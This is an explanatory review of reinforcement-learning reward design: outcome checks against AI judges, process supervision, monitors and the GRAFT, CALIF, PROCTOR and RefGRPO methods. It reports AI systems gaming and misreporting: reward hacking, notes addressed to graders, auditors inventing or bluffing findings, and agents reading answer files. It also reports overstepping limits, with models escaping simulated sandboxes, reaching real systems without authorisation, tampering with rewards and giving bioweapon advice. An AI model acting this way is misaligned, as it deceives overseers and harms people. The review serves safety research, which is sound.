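Suppose a trick appears in one attempt in 100 and reasoning about the grader in one in a million, and each round in which one of them helps multiplies its odds by 1.2. If all 200 rounds of training use the same environment, both grow equally fast and the trick keeps its lead of about 10,000 to one. If the rounds are split evenly over 20 environments, each with a different trick, each trick helps in only ten rounds and its odds grow about sixfold. Reasoning about the grader helps in all 200 and becomes more common than any of the tricks. In the toy model, enough diversity can make up for reward-seeking being very rare at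 the start. For language models this is a hypothesis, and the null result for Olmo 3 is a reason for caution.

A model could also earn high rewards for other reasons. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour about equally, and stresses that none is certain to arise. Developers can make them less likely with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that a shortcut is allowed on that task. Taking the shortcut then no longer means defying the developers, so training is less likely to favour defiance. Højmark and colleagues note that this only partly works and can still have undesirable effects on other tasks.

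### What Anthropic found in its own training runs

Most experiments on faulty rewards use small models and planted flaws. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what happened during the training of its frontier models. In February 2026, the company rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing two habits. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, having learned to do so in environments where the prompt included one. It also kept raising its score on a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic resumed from an earlier version of the model and changed the environments to keep the model from relearning these habits.

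By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes to them for about a month from April and in that time flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Some flawed environments had stayed in training because human reviewers wrongly dismissed automated warnings about them.

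Anthropic singles out environments that are vulnerable to cheating or impossible to solve without it. Impossible tasks are especially harmful under GRPO because any attempt that passes must have cheated, and GRPO reinforces a success most strongly when it is the only one in its group.

To see how far the effects could spread, Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-sized model on 80 such environments. Models had exploited some of them in real training runs, and reviewers had found the rest to be exploitable. In simulated cybersecurity tasks and other tests, the trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to Anthropic and to outsiders. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. In the cybersecurity simulations, the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public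 models misbehaved less.

This experiment is strong evidence that rewarded cheating can generalise to much worse behaviour, because the researchers changed the training of a single model and used real environments. It fits earlier experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Højmark and colleagues cite as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misbehaviour on unrelated prompts. But the 80 environments were chosen for their flaws, so the experiment shows the effect of concentrated exposure to flawed environments. A normal training mix weakens this effect by including sound environments and training meant to instil good behaviour. Anthropic also found that training of the latter kind can substantially reduce reward hacking and reward-seeking.

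The evidence about real incidents is weaker. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In some cases, the evaluators had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. When the models saw evidence that the systems were real, they may have explained it away, which resembles the self-serving reasoning that Baum describes. Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed, but in a later assessment it could not identify a single root cause. It found that such biased reasoning had become less common across its production models and suspected that better training environments were the reason.

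The same caution applies to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. That looks like reward-seeking, but the finding doesn't show which training reward produced the motive, or whether a check or a judge assigned that reward.

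### Approving the steps instead of the result

One response to these problems is process supervision, in which an overseer rewards each step for being a good step, whether or not it leads to success. An outcome reward reinforces whatever steps led to success, including ones nobody would have approved. Under process supervision, if the overseer wouldn't approve of opening the grading script, the agent gains nothing by opening it, even if doing so would help it pass later.

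This protection is strongest when rewards from later steps don't flow back to earlier ones. Suppose an agent writes its own tests in one step and its program in the next. If its only reward is for passing the tests at the end, it can learn to write weak tests because they are easier to pass. If an overseer instead rewards the tests only for how thorough they look, weak tests get a lower reward, and the agent has no reason to write them to make the next step easier.

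An agent trained on an overseer's approval can learn only what the overseer recognises as good. If an odd-looking step succeeds 80 percent of the time and a familiar one succeeds 60 percent of the time, outcome rewards favour the odd step. An overseer who approves only the familiar step holds the agent at 60 percent, and the agent repeats the misjudgment in every later task of that kind. How serious this is depends on the work. A company may gladly give up some performance for a payment system that its staff can follow, but the same limit would defeat the purpose of searching for a proof that no mathematician has thought of.

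Rewarding a model's reasoning is a risky form of process supervision, because the model can change what it writes without changing why it acts. Anthropic therefore tries to keep its rewards away from the model's private reasoning, but it found that configuration mistakes had caused a fraction of its runs to train on that reasoning. Not rewarding the reasoning doesn't guarantee that it is honest, if Baum is right that outcome rewards favour useful self-deception. But it avoids directly rewarding the model for hiding its thinking, which developers need to see to catch problems early.

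Monitors create a similar dilemma, because penalising every hack a monitor detects makes the hacks it misses relatively better rewarded. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAFT, a method meant to avoid this. When the monitor flags an attempt, the resulting update changes only a separate set of parameters, which the researchers remove after training. The model can still learn to hack during training, but much of what it learns about hacking is removed with those parameters. In their experiments, this could also prevent hacks the monitors could not detect, while the model still learned the intended task. The researchers have so far tested GRAFT only with small models and simple monitors.

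### What a policy takes from its judge

AI feedback can also teach habits that matter outside training. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded each investigation according to how concerning its findings were, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings. They then gave it targets with a known hidden behaviour and a yes-or-no reward, and it learned to announce conclusions it had not established. A developer who used either auditor would get unreliable reports about the models it examined.

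The reward became harder to exploit when a judge compared two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. The researchers also had to include targets with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. With such targets in half of the training batch, the auditor scored 72.7 for investigation quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model. Its score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99. The realism score of its scenarios rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above the larger model's 13.1, although the reward did not target realism separately. The auditor's skill also carried over to harder targets in a different software set-up.

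The three rewards were used on the same kind of task with the same starting model, but one produced a model that raised too many alarms, one a model that bluffed, and one a model that investigated fairly well. This suggests that what AI feedback teaches depends heavily on what the judge can see and compare, and on whether the training tasks include cases where the tempting answer is wrong.

A judge might also give higher scores to writing that resembles its own. Like other biases, this affects GRPO training only if it raises the scores of some responses in a group more than others. If the most typical responses score higher because they sound like the judge, training moves the policy towards the judge's usual phrasing and away from less familiar answers that may be better.

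Such a preference needn't outweigh the benefits. Lee and colleagues measured gains from self-judging with human annotators, and Simonds and colleagues did so with a formal checker, so a model judging itself can do more than reinforce its own style. These results don't show how much it also reinforces that style, which would be easy to miss when another model with similar preferences does the final evaluation.

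Developers can also use rewards to teach good habits on purpose, but those rewards have to be based on a person's or a model's judgment. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model on realistic conversations it had built to test traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare under pressure. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reports that OpenAI found broad improvements on other tests of safe and honest behaviour.

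Samyani and Jozdien tried to reproduce this with open models and their own synthetic data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 16 responses to each of 32 prompts per step. The trained model improved on the same traits in subject areas it had not trained on, and it did better on separate alignment tests. It also held up better when prompts asked it to play a harmful character. The effects were much weaker on two other models. The researchers suspect that their data were not good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve.

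## Comparing and combining the two signals

A fair comparison between outcome rewards and AI feedback requires training the same model on the same tasks and changing only the reward. On competition mathematics, majority voting worked about as well as gold answers early in training, and on Countdown, a well-instructed judge worked about as well as a formal checker. Both tasks have short answers that a program can grade reliably. On other tasks, either signal can perform better.

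### Training on either signal

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on grade-school word problems from GSM8K. In one version, the reward was 1 if the answer matched the gold answer and 0 otherwise. In the other, which they call RLME, they gave the model its own solution followed by the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log probability it assigned to "Yes".

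In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia. Their outcome check tested whether the agent's answer contained the text of the gold answer. Their judge received the question and the agent's answer but not the gold answer, and it could run its own searches before deciding.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies requests with constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. It compares using the program's check alone with adding a bonus based on a model's own probabilities, a method called CALIF, and with adding bonuses from a judge.

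In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) used a conventional reinforcement learning agent instead of a language model. The agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. It received the outcome reward only at the goal. The AI feedback came from a model that had compared pairs of situations and picked the one showing more progress.

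| Task | Model trained | Signals compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | Qwen3-4B-Base | Gold answers, or the model's own judgment | Both raised accuracy from about 30% to over 90% |
| Answering questions by searching | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Text match with gold answers, or a judge | The judge did better, especially when it shared the policy's weights |
| Following instructions with constraints | Five versions of Qwen3 and Tülu 3 | The check alone, or CALIF | Check alone: constraint score up from 27% to 45%, quality down from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. CALIF: 35% and 4.6 |
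| The same | Tülu 3 8B | CALIF, or a bonus from a stronger judge | CALIF: 29.8% and 5.2. Judge: 26.9% and 5.4 |
| The same | Qwen3-4B with reasoning | CALIF, or a bonus from a stronger judge | CALIF: 43.3% and 5.0. Judge: 41.0% and 5.3 |
| Grid world | Conventional agent | Reward at the goal, or AI feedback on progress | AI feedback led to a high success rate much sooner |

### Why the results differ

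Much of the difference comes from how good the check was. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, so comparing them with gold answers is almost always reliable, and a judge can do little more than match that reliability.

The right answer to a factual question can be written in many ways. If the gold answer is "United States of America", a text match rejects "the USA" but accepts a response that names five countries, including the right one. A judge can handle both cases. The judge's lead in the search experiment may therefore be due more to the weakness of text matching than to the strength of AI feedback, and a more flexible check might have narrowed it.

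In instruction following, the check did not measure whether the response answered the request. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation when it had no constraint, and three judges rated it 9.3 out of 10. When the model also had to include exactly five numbers, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". This response got full marks from the check but 2 out of 10 from the judges.

The check in the grid world was accurate, but the agent rarely earned the reward. AI feedback helped by also rewarding the agent for picking up the key and opening the door. This works only if the judge can interpret the task correctly. On a simulated robot task, where the judge had to compare images it interpreted poorly, the trained agent succeeded only 15 percent of the time. Results improved substantially after Klissarov and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on about 100 captioned images.

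The results also depend on how the final test was graded. Rentschler and Roberts used gold answers, so the judge-trained model had no advantage. Sun and colleagues don't state how they graded theirs. If they used the same text match as the training check, the judge-trained model won on the measure used to train the other model, which would be impressive. If they used a judge, the comparison favoured the judge-trained model.

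In the instruction-following experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality with the same prompt the judges used during training. This may explain why the stronger judge's bonus produced the highest quality ratings. On three other benchmarks, which grade responses against rubrics, CALIF scored best on all nine measures for Tülu 3 8B and on six of nine for Qwen3-4B.

What a judge is asked can matter as much as whether the reward comes from a judge or a check. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in every training problem, so the model could earn full reward by copying it. At test time they supplied a random answer instead. Models rewarded for matching the gold answer, or for giving an answer a judge considered correct, tended to copy the wrong answer and justify it. A model rewarded for reasoning that led logically from the question to an answer still got more than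 80 percent of the problems right.

### Letting the judge inspect the work

A judge that reads only the agent's account of its work can miss what the agent did. In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the judge tools to open files and query applications. Their method keeps the model's weights fixed and changes only the written instructions, rubrics and saved procedures that guide the agent and a separate evaluator. The agent and evaluator both run on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

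The agent first attempts the task twice. Each later round then has four steps:

1. The agent tries the task once with its current instructions and once with proposed new ones.
2. The evaluator inspects the results and records which requirements each attempt met, broke or left unclear.
3. A reviewer compares the current evaluator's findings with those of a proposed replacement. The replacement takes over only if the reviewer prefers it in both orders of presentation.
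4. The evaluator's findings determine which output to keep. The agent adopts its new instructions only if the attempt that used them wins.

An editor then uses the findings to propose further changes. In one marketing task, the evaluator found a contact sheet using an operation the agent had missed. The editor turned this into an instruction for the agent and a check for the evaluator to run whenever the agent reports a file as unavailable.

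The researchers tested the method on AutomationBench, which checks the saved state of business applications, on τ³ Banking, and on 133 professional tasks from GDPval. The first two columns show pass rates, and the third shows the average rubric score that GPT-5.6 Sol gave.

| Method | AutomationBench | τ³ Banking | GDPval tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3% | 35.1% | 70.8% |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the initial evaluator | 31.2% | 40.5% | 76.8% |
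| Verify by Doing without new inspections | 34.3% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0% | 49.5% | 82.4% |
| Another search method (HGM), without benchmark scores | 31.8% | 41.2% | 78.0% |
| HGM with benchmark scores | 42.6% | 56.4% | 83.6% |

Verify by Doing makes six attempts, so the best-of-six row is a fairer comparison than the single attempt. On AutomationBench, its lead is 14.7 points over the single attempt and 5.8 points over best-of-six. Much of the remaining lead may come from choosing better among the attempts. When the final evaluators chose from the same sets of six attempts as the initial evaluator, the pass rate rose by 4.6 points.

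The two HGM rows show how much reliable outcomes still help. Access to benchmark scores raised HGM's pass rate by 10.8 points on AutomationBench and 15.2 points on the banking test, while new inspections raised Verify by Doing's by 2.7 and 3.5 points on the same two tests. The version of HGM with benchmark scores has an unrealistic advantage, though, because it chooses its output using the same scores that decide its final result.

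Inspection doesn't prevent every mistake. In one finance task, the evaluator mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a failing output. The method also requires an environment that can be reset between attempts, and it resets the instructions after each task, so the agent's improvement doesn't carry over to the next. Three rounds with fixed weights also provide little evidence about whether a policy would learn to fool such an evaluator over hundreds of training steps.

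### Paying for quality only when the check passes

Developers can combine the signals by letting a judge add to the reward only when the check gives some credit. Yoon and colleagues used this rule for their judge bonuses:

reward = share of constraints met + 0.1 if the judge's score is above its usual average and the response meets at least one constraint

Each request had at most five constraints, so each constraint was worth at least 0.2 and the judge's bonus could never make up for missing one. But GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so if all eight responses meet every constraint and half of them earn the bonus, the other half are penalized as much as if they had failed the check. Once the policy reliably passes the check, what it learns therefore depends largely on the judge.

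CALIF uses the same rule but replaces the judge with a measure of how natural the response would be as an answer to the request without its constraints. Before training, the starting model answers each request once with the constraints and once without them. CALIF calculates each answer's average log-probability per token, given only the unconstrained request. These two values usually form a range, with the constrained answer at the lower end.

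During training, a response inside the range gets the 0.1 bonus if it meets at least one constraint. A response below the range gets only the check's reward, since it probably answers the request less well than the starting model did. A response above the range gets no reward, because it is suspiciously predictable.

The upper limit matters because, as with rewards for low entropy, a policy can raise its score through repetition. When the researchers instead gave a bonus that grew with the response's probability, the average length of Qwen3-1.7B's responses rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 4.0 to 1.9. Responses had to meet at least one constraint to earn this bonus, so such a requirement doesn't stop a policy from exploiting the quality signal.

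CALIF preserved quality, but on average it improved constraint scores less than half as much as the check alone did. A stronger KL penalty was a worse compromise. For Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality raised the constraint score only from 22.2 to 23.0 percent, while CALIF raised it to 28.8 percent.

Rentschler and Roberts instead combined the signals by rescaling both rewards and adding them. They trained a model to answer questions about a passage, with one reward for matching the gold answer and another based on a judge's assessment of whether the passage supported the model's answer. On a separate test where the passages contradict common knowledge, the model trained with the combined reward reached 70.4 percent accuracy, compared with 61.8 percent for training with gold answers alone. The test had 300 questions, so this gap is a little more than twice its sampling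 error.

On the question sets used for training, average accuracy was 57.0 percent with the combined reward, compared with 62.1 percent without it. Almost two-thirds of that difference came from one set, DROP, where accuracy was 24.2 percent instead of 50.7. DROP questions often require counting or arithmetic, so the judge may have undervalued answers that follow from the passage but don't appear in it. The researchers did not test this explanation.

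### Anchoring a judge with a few known answers

The model that learned mathematics from its own judgment at first matched the one trained on gold answers, but when Rentschler and Roberts continued training, its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. It had learned to repeat its final answer and add empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

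Using more judges didn't prevent the collapse. The researchers averaged the verdicts of the policy itself and three models from other developers, which made the reward smoother, but the policy found phrases that most of the judges accepted.

Giving the judge the correct answers to a small share of the problems worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had answers to 10 percent of the problems and declined only slightly when it had answers to 1 percent.

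The logarithm in the reward may be one reason so few answers were enough. Suppose the judge doesn't have the gold answer and gives one solution a 95 percent chance of being correct and another 99 percent. Their rewards differ by only 0.04. If the judge has the gold answer and gives a wrong solution a 0.1 percent chance and a correct one 99 percent, the rewards differ by about 6.9. RLME does not divide rewards by their standard deviation, so this one comparison can affect the policy more than a hundred comparisons like the first combined. Standard GRPO would remove much of this difference in scale, so 1 percent might not be enough there.

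Sun and colleagues used known answers to train the judge. In their full system, one model writes questions, answers them and judges the answers. The reward for writing a question is highest when the judge's verdicts on several attempts to answer it are evenly split, much as in R-Zero.

When the researchers did not train the judge, the question-writer learned by the third cycle to exploit this reward with questions that were far too hard or had no answer. The judge's verdicts on these were nearly random and therefore often split, so the question-writer earned high rewards while the agent stopped improving. Training the judge on the system's own data kept the agent improving for longer. Accuracy rose further when the researchers also trained the judge on examples built from 1 percent of a labelled dataset.

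These experiments suggest that a few gold labels can be more useful as a check on the judge than as ordinary training examples. Projected audit correction similarly uses a sample of labels to correct the errors of an outcome check. But both 1 percent results come from questions with short, definite answers, where one label settles whether the judge is right. A single label for a long report would give the judge much less information about the next report.

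### Letting mechanical checks overrule the judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running systems that automatically rewrite prompts for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. These systems also leave the model's weights unchanged, but they show how optimisation can exploit any part of the scoring process.

In one early system, a model rated the quality of code from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote the model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to the reference scores. The optimiser replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The model then returned text without any ratings, and the scoring program silently recorded a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the placeholder.

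The error fell because a constant middle score can have a lower error than a judge that is too generous. If the reference scores are 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives 4, 4 and 5, its average error is about 1.33. Giving 3 every time reduces the error to 0.67 but doesn't distinguish better code from worse.

Wahi's later design, PROCTOR, lets the judge reject a change but never approve one on its own. A change must first pass mechanical checks that limit how much the optimiser can edit, look for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still produces output in the agreed format. If the change passes these checks and the judge approves it, the system tests it and reverses it if the pass rate falls.

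PROCTOR also includes test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score shows that something has leaked. The idea came from a contract test in which one faulty case accidentally required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Agents that could read files from earlier runs found the expected answers and scored 100 percent, passing even the faulty case. Without access to those files, the score was 68.1 percent.

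Wahi counted 13 rejected or reversed changes across about 50 rounds of optimisation. Six had lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. The 13 also include the emptied rubric, which Wahi says a person caught after the system had adopted it.

This is useful evidence of what can go wrong, but weak evidence of how well PROCTOR works. The test suites had between 9 and 100 cases, and each pass rate comes from a single run. The strongest evidence of real improvement is a rise of 10.5 percentage points in the pass rate on held-out cases, but there were only 19 such cases, so the gain amounts to two. In addition, a model produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54 code projects.

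Mechanical checks can't correct bad labels either. In one compliance task, a data-processing bug marked some violations as acceptable. The optimiser then deleted correct tax rules from the agent's instructions because removing them improved agreement with the labels.

### Learning to judge from outcomes

An agent can use outcome rewards to learn how to judge itself, then continue training on its own judgments when outcomes are no longer available. Zhu (2026) tried this in *Closing the Reflection Gap* with models that translate questions into database queries. The model writes a query, receives the result, and then judges whether its answer is correct.

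Ordinary outcome training does little to improve this self-assessment. When an attempt fails and the model admits it, the low reward discourages both the mistake and the admission. After such training, a 7-billion-parameter model was right on 44.4 percent of the answers it marked as wrong.

Zhu's method, RefGRPO, adds a bonus of 0.1 whenever the self-assessment matches the outcome:

| | Says it is correct | Says it is wrong |
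|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 0.1 |

Solving the task still matters most, but the model now also receives a bonus for reporting a failure. The bonus applies for the first two-thirds of training and then stops, so that the final third can focus on accuracy. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of supposedly wrong answers that were actually right fell to 7.7 percent, and task accuracy rose from 75.1 to 76.5 percent.

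Zhu then continued training partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, using only their self-assessments as the reward. Accuracy rose from 67.1 to 69.9 percent in the model first trained with RefGRPO, and from 68.3 to 68.8 percent in the model first trained with ordinary outcome training. The model with ordinary training soon approved nearly all of its answers, so its rewards no longer distinguished between them. The RefGRPO model approved about 83 percent.

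Its final accuracy was close to the 70.2 percent that the same model reached when outcome rewards continued throughout. However, this result comes from a single small model on a task where the database's response gives useful evidence. The second stage lasted only two passes through the training data, so it doesn't show how long the self-assessment would remain reliable.

### When each outcome is expensive

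Some outcomes can be measured accurately but cost too much to measure after every attempt. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are trained. The true outcome is how much a proposal improves the finished model's predictions of unseen text. One test run can take about 45 hours on an advanced processor. Testing all 25,600 proposals in a typical training set-up would take more than 1.1 million processor-hours and cost over $16 million.

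Their method, LM2LM, has GPT-6 Sol predict the gain from each proposal after reading the results of 100 real experiments. The predicted gain is the main part of the reward for training Qwen3.8-27B. At three points during training, the researchers run some of the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rates highest and add the results to the records it reads. This brings the total to 200 real experiments.

LM2LM runs real experiments on the highest-rated proposals because training is about to reinforce them. In one case, GPT-6 Sol overestimated the benefit of a change to the optimiser of NanoChat, a small model. Without new results, the share of NanoChat proposals that included this change rose from 30 to 79 percent. With LM2LM, the first set of real experiments revealed the mistake, and the share fell to 8 percent.

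In a longer run, the researchers measured how often the predictions correctly ranked pairs of new proposals. With a fixed set of records, accuracy fell from 72 to 37 percent, which is worse than guessing. With new results added, it was still 61 percent at the end. Choosing the new experiments by rating also helped. The average gain was 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte when the researchers tested the highest-rated proposals, and 10.8 when they tested the same number of randomly chosen ones.

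The researchers judged the final proposals by running them, so a misleading prediction could not inflate the result. On standard language models, GPT-6 Sol's own proposals gained an average of 6.2 thousandths of a bit per byte, even when it had 300 real experiments to read. The trained model was therefore better on average than the model that had supplied its rewards. It had the higher average gain in only 52 percent of the test situations, but some of its gains were much larger.

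The data for LM2LM cost about $40,000, and training the model brought the total to about $56,000, compared with $60,000 for the 300 experiments. This saving was small. The larger benefit was being able to train on thousands of proposals that would have been far too expensive to test.

### Which signal suits which task

For mathematics and other tasks with definite answers and a reliable check, the evidence favours outcome rewards. A judge can match them for a while, but the policy can exploit it. If only a few problems have known answers, a judge anchored by those answers is a reasonable second choice.

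When a reliable check covers only part of the task, as in instruction following, the check should come first and a second signal should cover the rest. The second signal also needs limits, because the policy can exploit it while still passing the check. For factual questions whose answers can be worded in many ways, a judge that can look up evidence may be better than a rigid text match, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one experiment whose final grading is unclear.

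When no check exists for office work that leaves files or records behind, the best substitute is an evaluator that inspects them. This approach has improved outputs without benchmark scores, but so far only through changes to instructions. When real tests are accurate but take a lot of resources to run, a model's predictions can supply most of the rewards, as long as developers keep testing the proposals the model rates highest.

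The comparison is weakest for open-ended work such as reports and legal memos. The professional tasks from GDPval are the closest to such work, and a model graded their final results too, although it had expert rubrics and examples to guide it.
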